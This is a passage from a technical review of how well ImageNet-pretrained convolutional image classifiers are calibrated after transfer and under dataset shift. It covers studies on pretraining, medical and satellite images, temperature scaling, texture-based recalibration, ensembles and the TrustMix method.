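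Another possible cause is the size of the head's weights. The features can't change during probing, so the overconfidence that comes from training on the NLL has to build up in W. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) measured this in a transformer language model. On one dataset, probing increased the overall size of the head's weights from 0.8 to 31, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.8. A large head also helps explain why LP-FT preserves features, because a tiny change in φ(x) can then greatly change the logits W·φ(x) + b.

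In that experiment, LP-FT was only slightly worse calibrated than full fine-tuning. Before any correction, their ECEs were 0.217 and 0.212, both very poor. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.055 and 0.051. It suits this problem because dividing the logits by T is the same as dividing W and b by T, which undoes the growth of the head. Nobody has shown that the same growth explains the ResNet-50 results. It can't fully explain the Living-17 result, because a single temperature that made the LP-FT network less confident on shifted images would also have made it less confident on in-distribution images, where its calibration was already good.

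## Does ImageNet pretraining make the adapted network better calibrated?

On small photographs, convolutional networks that start from ImageNet weights are much better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, although the pretrained networks' shorter training may explain part of the difference. There is less evidence on medical images, and it is less consistent. The benefit probably shrinks as the target images look less like ImageNet photographs. The loss function and the labels can affect calibration more than the checkpoint does.

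### Pretraining as a way to save time

The question grew out of a dispute about accuracy. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, argued that pretraining mainly speeds up training. They tested this on object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph, using COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training images. They scored the networks by average precision, which measures how well the predicted boxes match the true ones on a scale from 0 to 100. With a ResNet-50 backbone and the shortest training schedule, the network pretrained on ImageNet scored 40.3 and the one that started from random weights scored 36.8. With three times as much training, they scored 41.1 and 41.3 respectively.

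Even then, the network trained from scratch had processed far fewer images than the pretrained one. It made about 72 passes through COCO, or 8.5 million images, while typical ImageNet pretraining alone makes 100 passes through 1.28 million images, or 128 million.

Pretraining still made no difference to the final score when He and colleagues cut the COCO training set to 10,000 images (26.0 with pretraining and 25.9 without). With 1,000 images it made a large difference (9.9 and 3.5). They put the threshold below which pretraining helps between 3,500 and 10,000 images. The threshold is probably higher for classification, because a COCO image contains about seven labelled objects and a classification image usually has one label. On PASCAL VOC, a detection dataset with 15,000 training images but only 2.3 objects in each, the network trained from scratch never caught up with the pretrained one.

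Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that pretraining does not necessarily reduce overfitting unless the target dataset is very small. They based this on detection scores and did not measure calibration, so their results would not have shown overfitting that raises only a network's confidence.

### Calibration with and without pretraining

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that pretraining improves a network's predicted probabilities even where it does little for accuracy. They pretrained a Wide ResNet 40-2, a convolutional network with 40 layers and twice the usual number of filters in each, on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images. They then fine-tuned all its layers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

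Their third target dataset was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. For this dataset, they pretrained on photographs of the same size and left out those 200 classes, so the network was first trained on them during fine-tuning.

They reported two calibration errors. The root-mean-square error is similar to the measure Trivedi and colleagues used, and the mean absolute error has the same form as ECE. They also measured how well low confidence identifies OOD images. The table gives all values as percentages, so a calibration error of 6.4 is 0.064 on the scale used so far, and an AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing.

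| Target data | Start | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | AUROC for OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 6.4 | 2.9 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 2.9 | 1.2 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | random | 13.3 | 10.3 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | pretrained | 3.6 | 2.5 | 83.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | random | 8.5 | 7.0 | 71.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | pretrained | 4.2 | 2.9 | 73.9 |

Pretraining more than halved both calibration errors on every dataset. The true improvement may be larger, because some of the pretrained networks' remaining error is probably noise. Hendrycks and colleagues used bins of 100 images. In a bin that size where a perfectly calibrated network has a confidence of 0.9, chance alone typically produces a gap of three percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

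### Was it the weights or the shorter training?

The two groups of networks differed in their training as well as their starting weights. Those that started from random weights trained for 100 passes through the target data, with dropout. The pretrained ones trained for 10 passes on CIFAR and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, without dropout and with a small learning rate of 0.001.

The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues traced to the NLL builds up late in training, so a network trained for a tenth as many passes has less time to develop it. The shorter training probably helped the pretrained networks' calibration, but removing dropout probably didn't, since dropout discourages overfitting.

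Hendrycks and colleagues found that when they gave 60% of the training images a wrong label, long training hurt accuracy because the network memorised the errors. They suggested pretraining as a remedy, partly because a pretrained network needs only brief fine-tuning. The same reasoning could apply to confidence. If so, pretraining improves calibration by making short training sufficient, and a developer who fine-tunes for 100 passes through the data may lose much of the benefit.

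Giving both networks the same schedule creates a different problem, because they can reach very different accuracies. *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight CNNs for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) compared accuracy this way on the same three datasets. It reports that ImageNet weights raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, from 92.0% to 97.4% on CIFAR-10, from 71.2% to 86.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 57.4% to 78.1% on Tiny ImageNet. Two networks that far apart in accuracy would probably differ in calibration too, whatever their features. A fair test would have to track calibration and accuracy throughout both training runs, to compare the networks at equal accuracy as well as at equal training length.

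On Tiny ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the pretrained network's root-mean-square error further, from 4.15 to 3.55. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report its effect on the network trained from scratch. If fitting a single temperature removed most of that network's error, as it did for the fine-tuned bird classifier of Guo and colleagues, pretraining would improve calibration little further on in-distribution images.

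### Detection of OOD images

Better calibration did not reliably bring better OOD detection. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC rose by almost 14 points, but on Tiny ImageNet it rose by only about two, even though pretraining halved the calibration error there as well. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged images really are OOD, went from 30.8 to 31.0 on Tiny ImageNet, so the flags were hardly more trustworthy than before.

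One possible reason is that the Tiny ImageNet networks were pretrained without the 200 target classes. The CIFAR networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs that included dogs, cats and trucks, so they might have had better features for those classes. But the Tiny ImageNet experiment also had larger images, more classes and a longer fine-tuning run, so the comparison can't isolate the reason.

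The AUROC values also average over OOD images as different as random noise, textures and photographs of scenes. The average could rise because the network became less confident about noise, which would be of little use to a pathologist worried about an unfamiliar stain.

### Larger pretraining datasets

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) tested whether more pretraining improves calibration in BiT ("Big Transfer") networks, a family of ResNets designed for fine-tuning. The experiments varied either the number of pretraining images or the number of pretraining steps, keeping the other fixed, and every network was then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The number of images had little consistent effect on calibration error. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

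Those tests used in-distribution images. On shifted data, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, found a clearer benefit. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks, with between 3 million and 600 million weights, on four datasets that each contain several kinds of image. One dataset, for instance, has art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven classes. The researchers held back one kind of image, such as art, and trained on the others. (They call the held-back images "out-of-distribution", but the classes are the same, so these are shifted data.)

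ECE on the held-back images fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. It also fell when the same design was pretrained on a larger dataset. Most of the pretraining datasets were versions of ImageNet, with between 1.4 and 14 million images. The networks included ResNets, ConvNeXts and transformers. VGG networks, an older convolutional design, did not follow the trend, and EfficientNets were less accurate and worse calibrated on shifted images than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

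A lower ECE here may reflect higher accuracy more than lower confidence. Suppose two networks both have a mean confidence of 0.95 on shifted images, but one gets 70% of them right and the other 85%. If both are overconfident in every bin, their ECEs are 0.25 and 0.10, and the difference comes entirely from accuracy. Larger networks and larger pretraining datasets raised accuracy on the held-back images, so this could explain part of the improvement in ECE.

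A network can have a low ECE even when its accuracy is very low. With seven equally common classes, a network that assigns every class a probability of 1/7 is useless but has an ECE of zero. Naganuma and colleagues therefore recommend comparing ECE mainly among accurate networks. They also found that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning, improved calibration but could reduce accuracy on images that looked very different from the training data.

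All 100 networks were pretrained, so the study shows which checkpoints work better but not how a network trained from scratch would have done. Comparing checkpoints is more useful to a developer who has already decided to use one.

### Target images unlike ImageNet photographs

Pretraining can improve calibration even when it does not include the target classes. In the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, it helped on Tiny ImageNet although that dataset's classes were left out of pretraining. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, pretraining on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, gave a root-mean-square calibration error of 3.1, almost as low as the 2.9 with ImageNet. But Places365, ImageNet and all three target datasets consist of ordinary colour photographs, so these results provide little evidence about X-rays or tissue images.

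Mohta and Raffel (2021) responded to Hendrycks and colleagues in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*. They found that pretraining improves calibration less when there is a domain shift between the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks. This shift is already present when training begins, unlike a change of scanner after the network is in use.

In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BiT networks to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays, detect breast cancer in mammograms and identify skin conditions in photographs. The largest network had 380 million weights, and the largest pretraining dataset had 300 million web images. Their baseline, a standard ResNet-50, was itself pretrained on ImageNet, so the experiment shows what larger-scale pretraining adds.

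On X-rays and mammograms, neither network size nor the pretraining data had much effect on ECE. On skin photographs, the BiT networks were better calibrated than the baseline, and those pretrained on larger datasets were always better calibrated than those pretrained on the usual 1.3 million ImageNet images. Mustafa and colleagues note that the skin photographs look quite similar to natural images, while X-rays and mammograms come from specialist equipment and have very different statistics. The results therefore fit the idea that similarity to the pretraining images matters.

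These results also fit other explanations. The largest BiT network improved accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on skin photographs and AUROC by 1.2 points on each of the other two tasks. Training also differed between tasks. For skin conditions, Mustafa and colleagues used averaged ratings from several dermatologists as labels, which might give one diagnosis 0.7 and another 0.3 and so discourage extreme confidence. For mammograms, they used focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well. ECE varied much more between tasks than between networks, and they suspected that the choice of labels and loss affected it more than pretraining did.

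*Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (2023) compared pretrained and random weights more directly and found a significant advantage for pretrained weights, even on medical images. Larger networks with random weights had worse performance and worse calibration. Networks that combined pretrained weights with self-supervised training, which needs no labels, were usually the best calibrated. But the paper also reports a comparison with no definite trend among the three kinds of training.

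If distance from ImageNet is the problem, pretraining on medical images should help. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) compared large pretrained models for medical images and found that those pretrained specifically for the medical field had lower ECE, with few exceptions. It also found that models with supervised ImageNet pretraining generally had higher ECE than self-supervised ones, even when the backbone stayed frozen. Models of this kind are mostly transformers, so the finding may not apply to a ResNet-50. Hekler and colleagues tested convolutional networks and found that their ImageNet results carried over only partly to four biomedical datasets. They attributed good calibration on shifted ImageNet photographs largely to pretraining on very large amounts of similar data.

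Differences between architectures can be as large as the effect of medical pretraining. *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology* compared frozen backbones on images of thyroid cells. ECE was 0.025 for MedSigLIP, a transformer with medical pretraining, 0.044 for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, and 0.082 for an ImageNet-pretrained transformer. The gap between the two ImageNet networks was twice the gap between the ResNet-50 and MedSigLIP.

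Pretraining on images that closely match the target data does not always give the best calibration. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* tested three frozen backbones on grading diabetic eye disease: MedSigLIP, an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet-B0, and RETFound, a transformer pretrained on retinal images. MedSigLIP was better calibrated than both of the others, including RETFound. After temperature scaling, the backbones' ECEs on the development data were between 0.014 and 0.022, so they differed by at most 0.008. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* found that recalibration did not consistently remove such differences. The two findings are compatible, because temperature scaling can shrink the differences without changing which model is best calibrated.

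For convolutional networks, the best recent experiment on similarity measured only accuracy. In *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five convolutional networks on chest CT scans, brain MRI scans and X-rays of bones, starting from random weights, ImageNet weights or weights pretrained on radiology images. They ran each combination ten times and stopped each run when the validation loss no longer improved, which avoids the fixed schedules that complicate the results of Hendrycks and colleagues. ImageNet weights gave the best F1-score, a measure that combines precision and recall, in 12 of the 15 combinations of network and task. The three exceptions were all on chest CT, where the training set was smallest and the best weights came from RadiologyNET, a dataset consisting mostly of CT scans.

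Kršul and colleagues caution that they did not vary similarity, dataset size and network capacity independently. A DenseNet-121 also classified only 29% of chest CT scans correctly when it started from RadImageNet weights, compared with 78% when it started from random weights. Similarity can't explain this failure, because RadImageNet is a radiology dataset that contains CT scans.

Computing ECE before and after temperature scaling in the same experiment would show whether pretraining on images similar to the target images improves convolutional networks' calibration or only their accuracy. Until this is tested, similarity to ImageNet is a reasonable guide to how much benefit to expect, but a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities on in-distribution images has stronger evidence for fitting a temperature than for switching to more similar pretraining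 data.

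## Does good calibration on the target test set last when the images change?

Suppose a hospital tests a two-class tumour classifier on 1,000 images, and the classifier assigns each one a confidence of 0.95. The scanner that produced the training data also produced 940 of these images, and the classifier gets 893 of them right, or 95%. The other 60 come from a new scanner, and it gets only 30 of those right. Overall accuracy is 92.3%. All the images fall into the same confidence bin, so ECE is 0.95 − 0.923 = 0.027, which would count as good in most papers. On the new scanner's images, though, accuracy is 50%, no better than random guessing, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.45.

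The pooled figure is low only because images from the new scanner are rare. If they make up a share s of the test set, then

ECE = 0.45 × s

When 6% of the images come from the new scanner, the ECE is 0.027. Once the hospital retires the old scanner, all the images come from the new one and the ECE is 0.45, although the network hasn't changed. A standard held-out test set has no images from the new scanner, so the ECE measured on it would be zero.

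The gap is easy to find if the hospital records which scanner made each image and has labels for some of them. Sixty labeled images from the new scanner are enough here, because the classifier's true accuracy on that scanner is plausibly between 37% and 63%, so the true gap is very likely at least 0.32.

Experiments on photographs, medical scans and satellite images show that calibration holds under small changes in the images and usually fails under large ones. Temperature scaling doesn't reliably prevent this failure, and it sometimes makes calibration on the changed images worse.

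### Why one temperature can't suit both scanners

Temperature scaling picks the temperature T that minimises NLL on validation images. Setting the derivative of the NLL to zero shows what the chosen T achieves:

Σᵢ zᵢ(true class) = Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ zᵢₖ

The left side adds up the logits of the true classes over all validation images. The right side is the expected total if the rescaled probabilities were correct. Only the totals have to match, so overconfidence on some images can offset underconfidence on others.

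In the hospital example, every image has the same pair of logits, so the condition reduces to confidence equaling accuracy. This holds on the 940 familiar images, so fitting T on them gives T = 1, which leaves the confidence unchanged. If the hospital fits T on all 1,000 images instead, it gets T = 1.19 and a confidence of 0.923 on every image. The classifier is then underconfident by 0.027 on the old scanner and overconfident by 0.423 on the new one. Lowering the confidence to the correct 0.5 for the new scanner would require an infinite temperature, which would make the classifier underconfident by 0.45 on the old one.

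So the hospital can't work out the right temperature for the new scanner from the familiar images alone. With enough labelled images from the new scanner, it could fit a second temperature just for that scanner. Without them, it has to hope that the network's confidence falls about as much as its accuracy. That can happen, since blurred or noisy images often produce less extreme logits, but only experiments can show how often.

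### ImageNet classifiers on altered photographs

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gave an optimistic answer after comparing 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Yaniv Ovadia and others had earlier found that a recalibration method that works well on familiar images may not work well on shifted ones. The 2021 paper compared families of networks instead of recalibration methods, and found that the families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best on several shifted versions of it. It therefore called it reasonable to hope that good in-distribution calibration generally carries over to unanticipated shifts.

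Even in that study, the ranking on clean images did not always carry over to corrupted ones. Within most families, including the BiT ResNets, the larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. A developer who picked a smaller network for its lower ECE on clean images would therefore have got worse calibration on heavily corrupted ones.

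Hekler and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks and found a less reassuring pattern. They fitted each temperature on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images. They tested the networks on the remaining clean images, on 95 artificially corrupted versions (19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels) and on two collections of real photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs gathered by the original procedure. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, so it is harder for ResNets by design.

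The newer networks were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, classified 86.2% of them correctly with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. An older transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its ECE was only 0.038 before scaling and 0.021 after.

Before any correction, the newer networks' ECE fell as the images got worse. On ImageNet-V2 it dropped by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks had not become more reliable. Shift lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so if a network starts out underconfident, the gap between the two shrinks before the network becomes overconfident.

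Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that would otherwise offset some of the drop in accuracy when the images change. If the network is underconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.094 at an accuracy of 0.86 implies a mean confidence of about 0.77. Suppose a shift lowers accuracy to 0.76 and confidence to 0.73, leaving the network underconfident by 0.03. A temperature below 1 that raises confidence on clean images from 0.77 to 0.86 might also raise it on shifted images from 0.73 to 0.82. The network would then be perfectly calibrated on average on clean images but overconfident by 0.06 on shifted ones, twice the error it had on them before scaling.

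Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal. In EVA, one of the newer transformers, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth corruption level and by 0.034 at the fifth. More flexible recalibration methods also raised it at those levels. Recalibrating ConvNeXt improved its calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 and the older transformer benefited on both collections, though less on ImageNet-A, the harder of the two.

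Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, report results for convolutional networks that show both outcomes side by side. Their corrupted images are all at the highest level. The ImageNet network came ready-trained, and the researchers trained the CIFAR networks from scratch. The table gives ECE:

| Network and dataset | Test images | Before correction | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
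| ResNet-152, ImageNet | clean | 0.132 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | corrupted | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| WideResNet 28-10, CIFAR-100 | clean | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| WideResNet 28-10, CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 0.288 | 0.225 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | clean | 0.114 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 0.332 | 0.185 |

The ResNet-152 behaves like an underconfident network, and correcting its confidence on clean images more than quadrupled its calibration error on corrupted ones. The CIFAR networks behave like overconfident ones, so their correction lowers confidence. Corrupted images also call for lower confidence, but the correction is much too small for them.

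The fitted temperature shows a developer which case applies. If T is above 1, temperature scaling will probably help on shifted images too, though not enough. If T is below 1, it may do harm. Mattei and Loureiro's safeguard for small validation sets, never using a temperature below 1, would also avoid this harm, but it would leave the network underconfident on familiar images.

### Fine-tuning on medical images

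All the ImageNet networks in these experiments classified ImageNet's own classes. To see what happens after transfer, Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet, a ConvNeXt and two transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet, on four medical datasets: 780 ultrasound images of breast lesions, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 scans of the retina. The researchers used LP-FT and, in its second stage, set smaller learning rates for earlier layers.

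The two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. This is the opposite of the 2021 study's result, where the best-calibrated families on ImageNet were not convolutional. The breast dataset is weak evidence because its test set, drawn from 780 images, is small enough for chance to inflate ECE noticeably.

Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections. They helped about as much on the skin photographs as on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three datasets. The more flexible methods that had performed best on ImageNet did worse here, probably because there were far fewer validation images to fit them on.

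Hekler and colleagues also tested the skin photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels. Some were general, such as noise and blur, and others imitated problems in a clinic, such as black corners or lettering on the image. As the corruptions raised classification error, ECE rose in every network, including ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy under corruption, well ahead of the ResNet, so it remains a sensible choice of backbone. But its calibration had held up better on corrupted ImageNet photographs, and that did not predict how corruption would affect its calibration after fine-tuning.

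This is the most direct evidence on fine-tuned ImageNet CNNs, but it is limited to one dataset and artificial corruptions. A different dermatoscope or patient population may change the images in ways that none of the 15 corruptions imitates.

### Natural shifts between scanners, hospitals and places

The largest study of natural shifts is by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. It covers eight tasks and 420 networks. Several of the shifts are close to the hospital example:

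- In the mammography task, the networks learned to grade breast density on images from one scanner model, and the researchers tested them on images from five others.
- In the tissue task, the training slides came from three hospitals and the shifted ones from two more, with different staining.
- In the eye-disease task, the training photographs came from the United States and the shifted ones from India and France.

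The other tasks were chest X-rays from another hospital system, camera-trap photographs from new places, new subtypes of animals and objects, and drawings in place of photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues combined five training losses with ten ways of correcting the probabilities after training.

The most effective correction for a single network used photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks. The researchers added about one texture photograph for every ten labelled validation images, gave each texture a label with equal probability for every class, and then fitted the temperature as usual. On all eight tasks, correction methods that used the textures gave the best calibration on shifted images.

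The hospital example shows why this works and what its drawback is. Suppose we add 94 textures to the 940 familiar images, and the classifier also gives the textures a confidence of 0.95. The best confidence for a texture is 0.5, so the textures raise the fitted temperature. The fit now gives T = 1.28 and a confidence of 0.909 on every image. The gap on the new scanner falls from 0.45 to 0.41, but the classifier becomes underconfident by 0.04 on the old scanner, where it had been perfectly calibrated.

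The textures therefore carry no information about the new scanner. They lower confidence generally, which helps on shifted images because networks are usually overconfident there. Two of the study's results fit this reading. First, the benefit did not depend on how much the textures resembled the target images, and both mammograms and photographs of animals benefited. Second, the choice of correction method made no significant difference once the textures were included. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data that computes a separate temperature for each image.

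The drawback in the example also appeared in the experiments. On several tasks, the methods with the lowest ECE on shifted images had a clearly higher ECE on familiar ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the images will change and how much harm a wrong probability does in each case. A held-out test set from the original source can't settle the question, because lowering confidence to allow for shift always looks like a mistake on those images.

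Changing the training loss can lower confidence in a similar way. With label smoothing at the setting used here, a network with four classes trains towards a probability of 0.9625 for the true class instead of 1. Entropy regularisation rewards spread-out predictions. Among networks with no later correction, those trained with both techniques had the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks, and in two of the tasks their ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. For networks trained from scratch, the results of combining the techniques were statistically indistinguishable from those of correcting an ordinary network with textures, so there is little reason to use both the combination and the correction.

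Density-aware calibration was less reliable. This method raises the temperature for images whose features lie far from those of the training images. It improved calibration substantially on mammograms, worsened it on tissue slides in some combinations, and changed it little on the chest X-rays.

These findings should be applied to ImageNet-pretrained CNNs with some care, because the study did not test any. Its convolutional networks (ResNets, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ConvNeXt) all started from random weights. Its pretrained networks were large encoders such as DINOv2, CLIP and, for the medical tasks, BioMedCLIP, mostly transformers trained on far more data than ImageNet. The pretrained networks were much better calibrated on shifted images, and a comparison of one transformer design with and without pretraining suggests that pretraining, rather than network size, was responsible.

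The texture correction worked in both groups, so it would probably work for an ImageNet CNN too. It is still unknown how well such a network would be calibrated before the correction, and how much calibration on familiar images it would lose. There was also more data than in most transfer learning, since the smallest training set that Roschewitz and colleagues list has 35,126 images. With 50 validation images, the recipe would use five textures, and the fitted temperature would depend heavily on which five.

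### Correcting an ensemble before or after averaging

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. Roschewitz and colleagues built each of theirs from three of their trained networks, chosen at random, so the members usually differed in design or pretraining and varied more than three networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint would. These ensembles were better calibrated on shifted images than single networks, regardless of correction method, and ensembles of pretrained networks were the best calibrated.

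Fitting a temperature for each ensemble member and then averaging their predictions gave lower ECE on shifted images. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature for the whole ensemble gave lower ECE on familiar images for most tasks.

The likely reason is that averaging itself lowers confidence. Suppose three networks each have a confidence of 0.9 on a two-class image, but two favour the first class and one favours the second. Their average probability for the first class is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63. An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually more accurate. An ensemble of well-calibrated networks therefore tends to be underconfident on familiar images, so its accuracy can fall somewhat when the images change before it becomes overconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging raises the ensemble's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar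 images, which removes this margin, as it did for ConvNeXt.

This would also explain a result that surprised the researchers. Adding textures to the validation images helped single networks but often made ensembles' calibration worse, both on familiar images and on several of the shifted test sets. Textures and averaging each lower an ensemble's confidence, and together they can lower it too much. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member, without textures.

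### Frozen backbones and satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence for frozen ImageNet CNNs in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained linear heads on 16 frozen backbones for four tasks that involve recognising types of land or scene in satellite or aerial images. Eight backbones had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on other photographs (mostly ImageNet), and one was a baseline without learned features. They fitted a temperature for each head on 400 clean images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels.

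On clean images, the satellite and general-purpose groups were almost equally well calibrated, with average ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. At the third level of cloud, these rose to 0.400 and 0.241. With temperature scaling they were 0.403 and 0.251, so scaling did not improve calibration on average.

Among the general-purpose backbones, almost the whole increase came from a single transformer. The four convolutional backbones show more clearly what happened:

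| Frozen backbone | Clean ECE | ECE at cloud level 3 | Change at level 3 from temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.030 | 0.27 | −0.025 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.039 | 0.30 | +0.044 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.044 | 0.27 | −0.018 |
| ConvNeXt-L (DINOv3) | 0.048 | 0.26 | +0.003 |

All four were well calibrated on clean images and badly overconfident under cloud. Temperature scaling slightly reduced the overconfidence under cloud in two of them, slightly increased it in one and hardly changed it in the other. One would expect this if each temperature raised or lowered confidence to correct a small error on clean images that was unrelated to the much larger error under cloud.

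Cloud at this level cut average accuracy over all 16 backbones from 84% to 34%, and cloud at the fifth level, which covers the whole image, cut it to 15%. A network can't be expected to classify land hidden by cloud, but a calibrated one would have lowered its confidence to match its accuracy, and these did not. Calibration lasted under mild changes. With the ResNet-50, ECE was still 0.03 and 0.04 at the first two levels of motion blur, and reached 0.20 only at the fifth.

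Calibration on clean images was also a poor basis for choosing a backbone. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 backbones by ECE on clean images and again at the third level of cloud, the rank correlation was 0.07, so only about 54% of pairs of backbones kept their order, hardly more than by chance. The ranking by accuracy carried over somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.39. With only 16 backbones these figures are imprecise, but the correlations fell as the images got worse under all three kinds of corruption.

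Two other methods did a little more than temperature scaling. Averaging five linear heads, trained separately on the same frozen features, lowered the ResNet-50's ECE at the third level of cloud by only 0.030, to about 0.24. Replacing the linear head with a Gaussian process, a model that produces a distribution over possible classifiers, roughly halved the overconfidence under severe cloud. But it also tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, which makes this a worse version of the trade-off seen with the textures.

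Surprisingly, pretraining on satellite images made calibration under cloud worse. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite backbones' features changed less when the images deteriorated. These backbones scored about 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means the arrangement of the features is unchanged, while the general-purpose backbones scored about 0.61. But the satellite backbones lost just as much accuracy as the general-purpose ones. If the features hardly change, the logits hardly change either, and the head keeps giving the confidence it learned on clean images.

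This explanation is plausible but unproven. The two groups also differed in architecture, size and training method. One of the satellite backbones had stable features and was the least overconfident of all. Lehmann and colleagues kept every backbone frozen, so they can't say whether full fine-tuning would have changed the result.

### Lowering confidence only on unfamiliar images

Corrections that lower confidence on every image have to trade calibration on familiar images against calibration on shifted ones. To avoid this trade-off, a method has to lower confidence only on unfamiliar images. TrustMix, a method from Ziomek and colleagues, is meant to do this without retraining the network or using any shifted images.

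It first measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the training images, relative to how much those features normally vary. It does this at several layers and averages the results into one number, D(x). A small neural network g then turns the distance into a trust weight between 0 and 1:

τ(x) = sigmoid(−g(D(x)))

The design of g guarantees that trust never rises with distance and goes to zero as the distance grows without limit. The weight then mixes the image's own logits z(x), after an adjustment of scale and offset, with a fixed set of fallback logits μ₀, the network's average logits over the training data:

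μ(x) = τ(x) · (αz(x) + β) + (1 − τ(x)) · μ₀

TrustMix also assigns a variance to each logit and uses it to shrink the logits before the softmax.

In the hospital example, the two logits differ by 2.94 when confidence is 0.95. If the classes are equally common, the fallback logits are roughly equal, so a trust weight of 0.5 halves the difference to 1.47 and lowers confidence to 0.81, before any shrinkage. A weight near zero brings confidence close to 0.5, which is correct for the new scanner. Images from the old scanner, with a weight near 1, would keep their confidence of 0.95.

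The method can learn g from familiar validation images alone because some are more unusual than others, and the network tends to make more mistakes on the unusual ones. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant validation images, results on corrupted data were usually much worse than when they removed the same number at random. The method therefore extrapolates from a few unusual validation images to entirely unfamiliar images. It had 25,000 validation images to learn from for ImageNet, but a medical dataset with a few hundred would contain very few unusual ones.

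On the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, TrustMix reduced ECE to 0.033 on clean images and 0.192 on corrupted ones, better than temperature scaling on both. On the ImageNet ResNet-152, it reached 0.017 and 0.069, again far better than temperature scaling, which had raised ECE on corrupted images to 0.183. Ziomek and colleagues conclude that their method had the lowest ECE on corrupted images, or tied for it, in every setting. But in their own results, the uncorrected ResNet-152 had a lower ECE on corrupted images, at 0.040, and a better NLL, at 3.49 compared with 3.67. TrustMix gave this network good calibration on clean images while raising its ECE on corrupted ones much less than temperature scaling did.

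None of these experiments transferred an image classifier to a new dataset. The CIFAR networks started from random weights, the ImageNet networks were trained and tested on ImageNet images, and all the shifts for image classifiers were artificial corruptions at the highest severity level. A change of scanner might be much subtler, and a subtle change is harder to detect with a distance measure.

The distance was only moderately informative in these tests. Its rank correlation with the NLL of individual images was between 0.32 and 0.40 for the three image classifiers that Ziomek and colleagues checked, one of which was a transformer. If the new scanner's images have features well inside the familiar range, D(x) stays small, the trust weight stays near 1, and the classifier still reports 0.95 confidence on images it gets right half the time.

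## Why can pretrained features hide that an image is unfamiliar?

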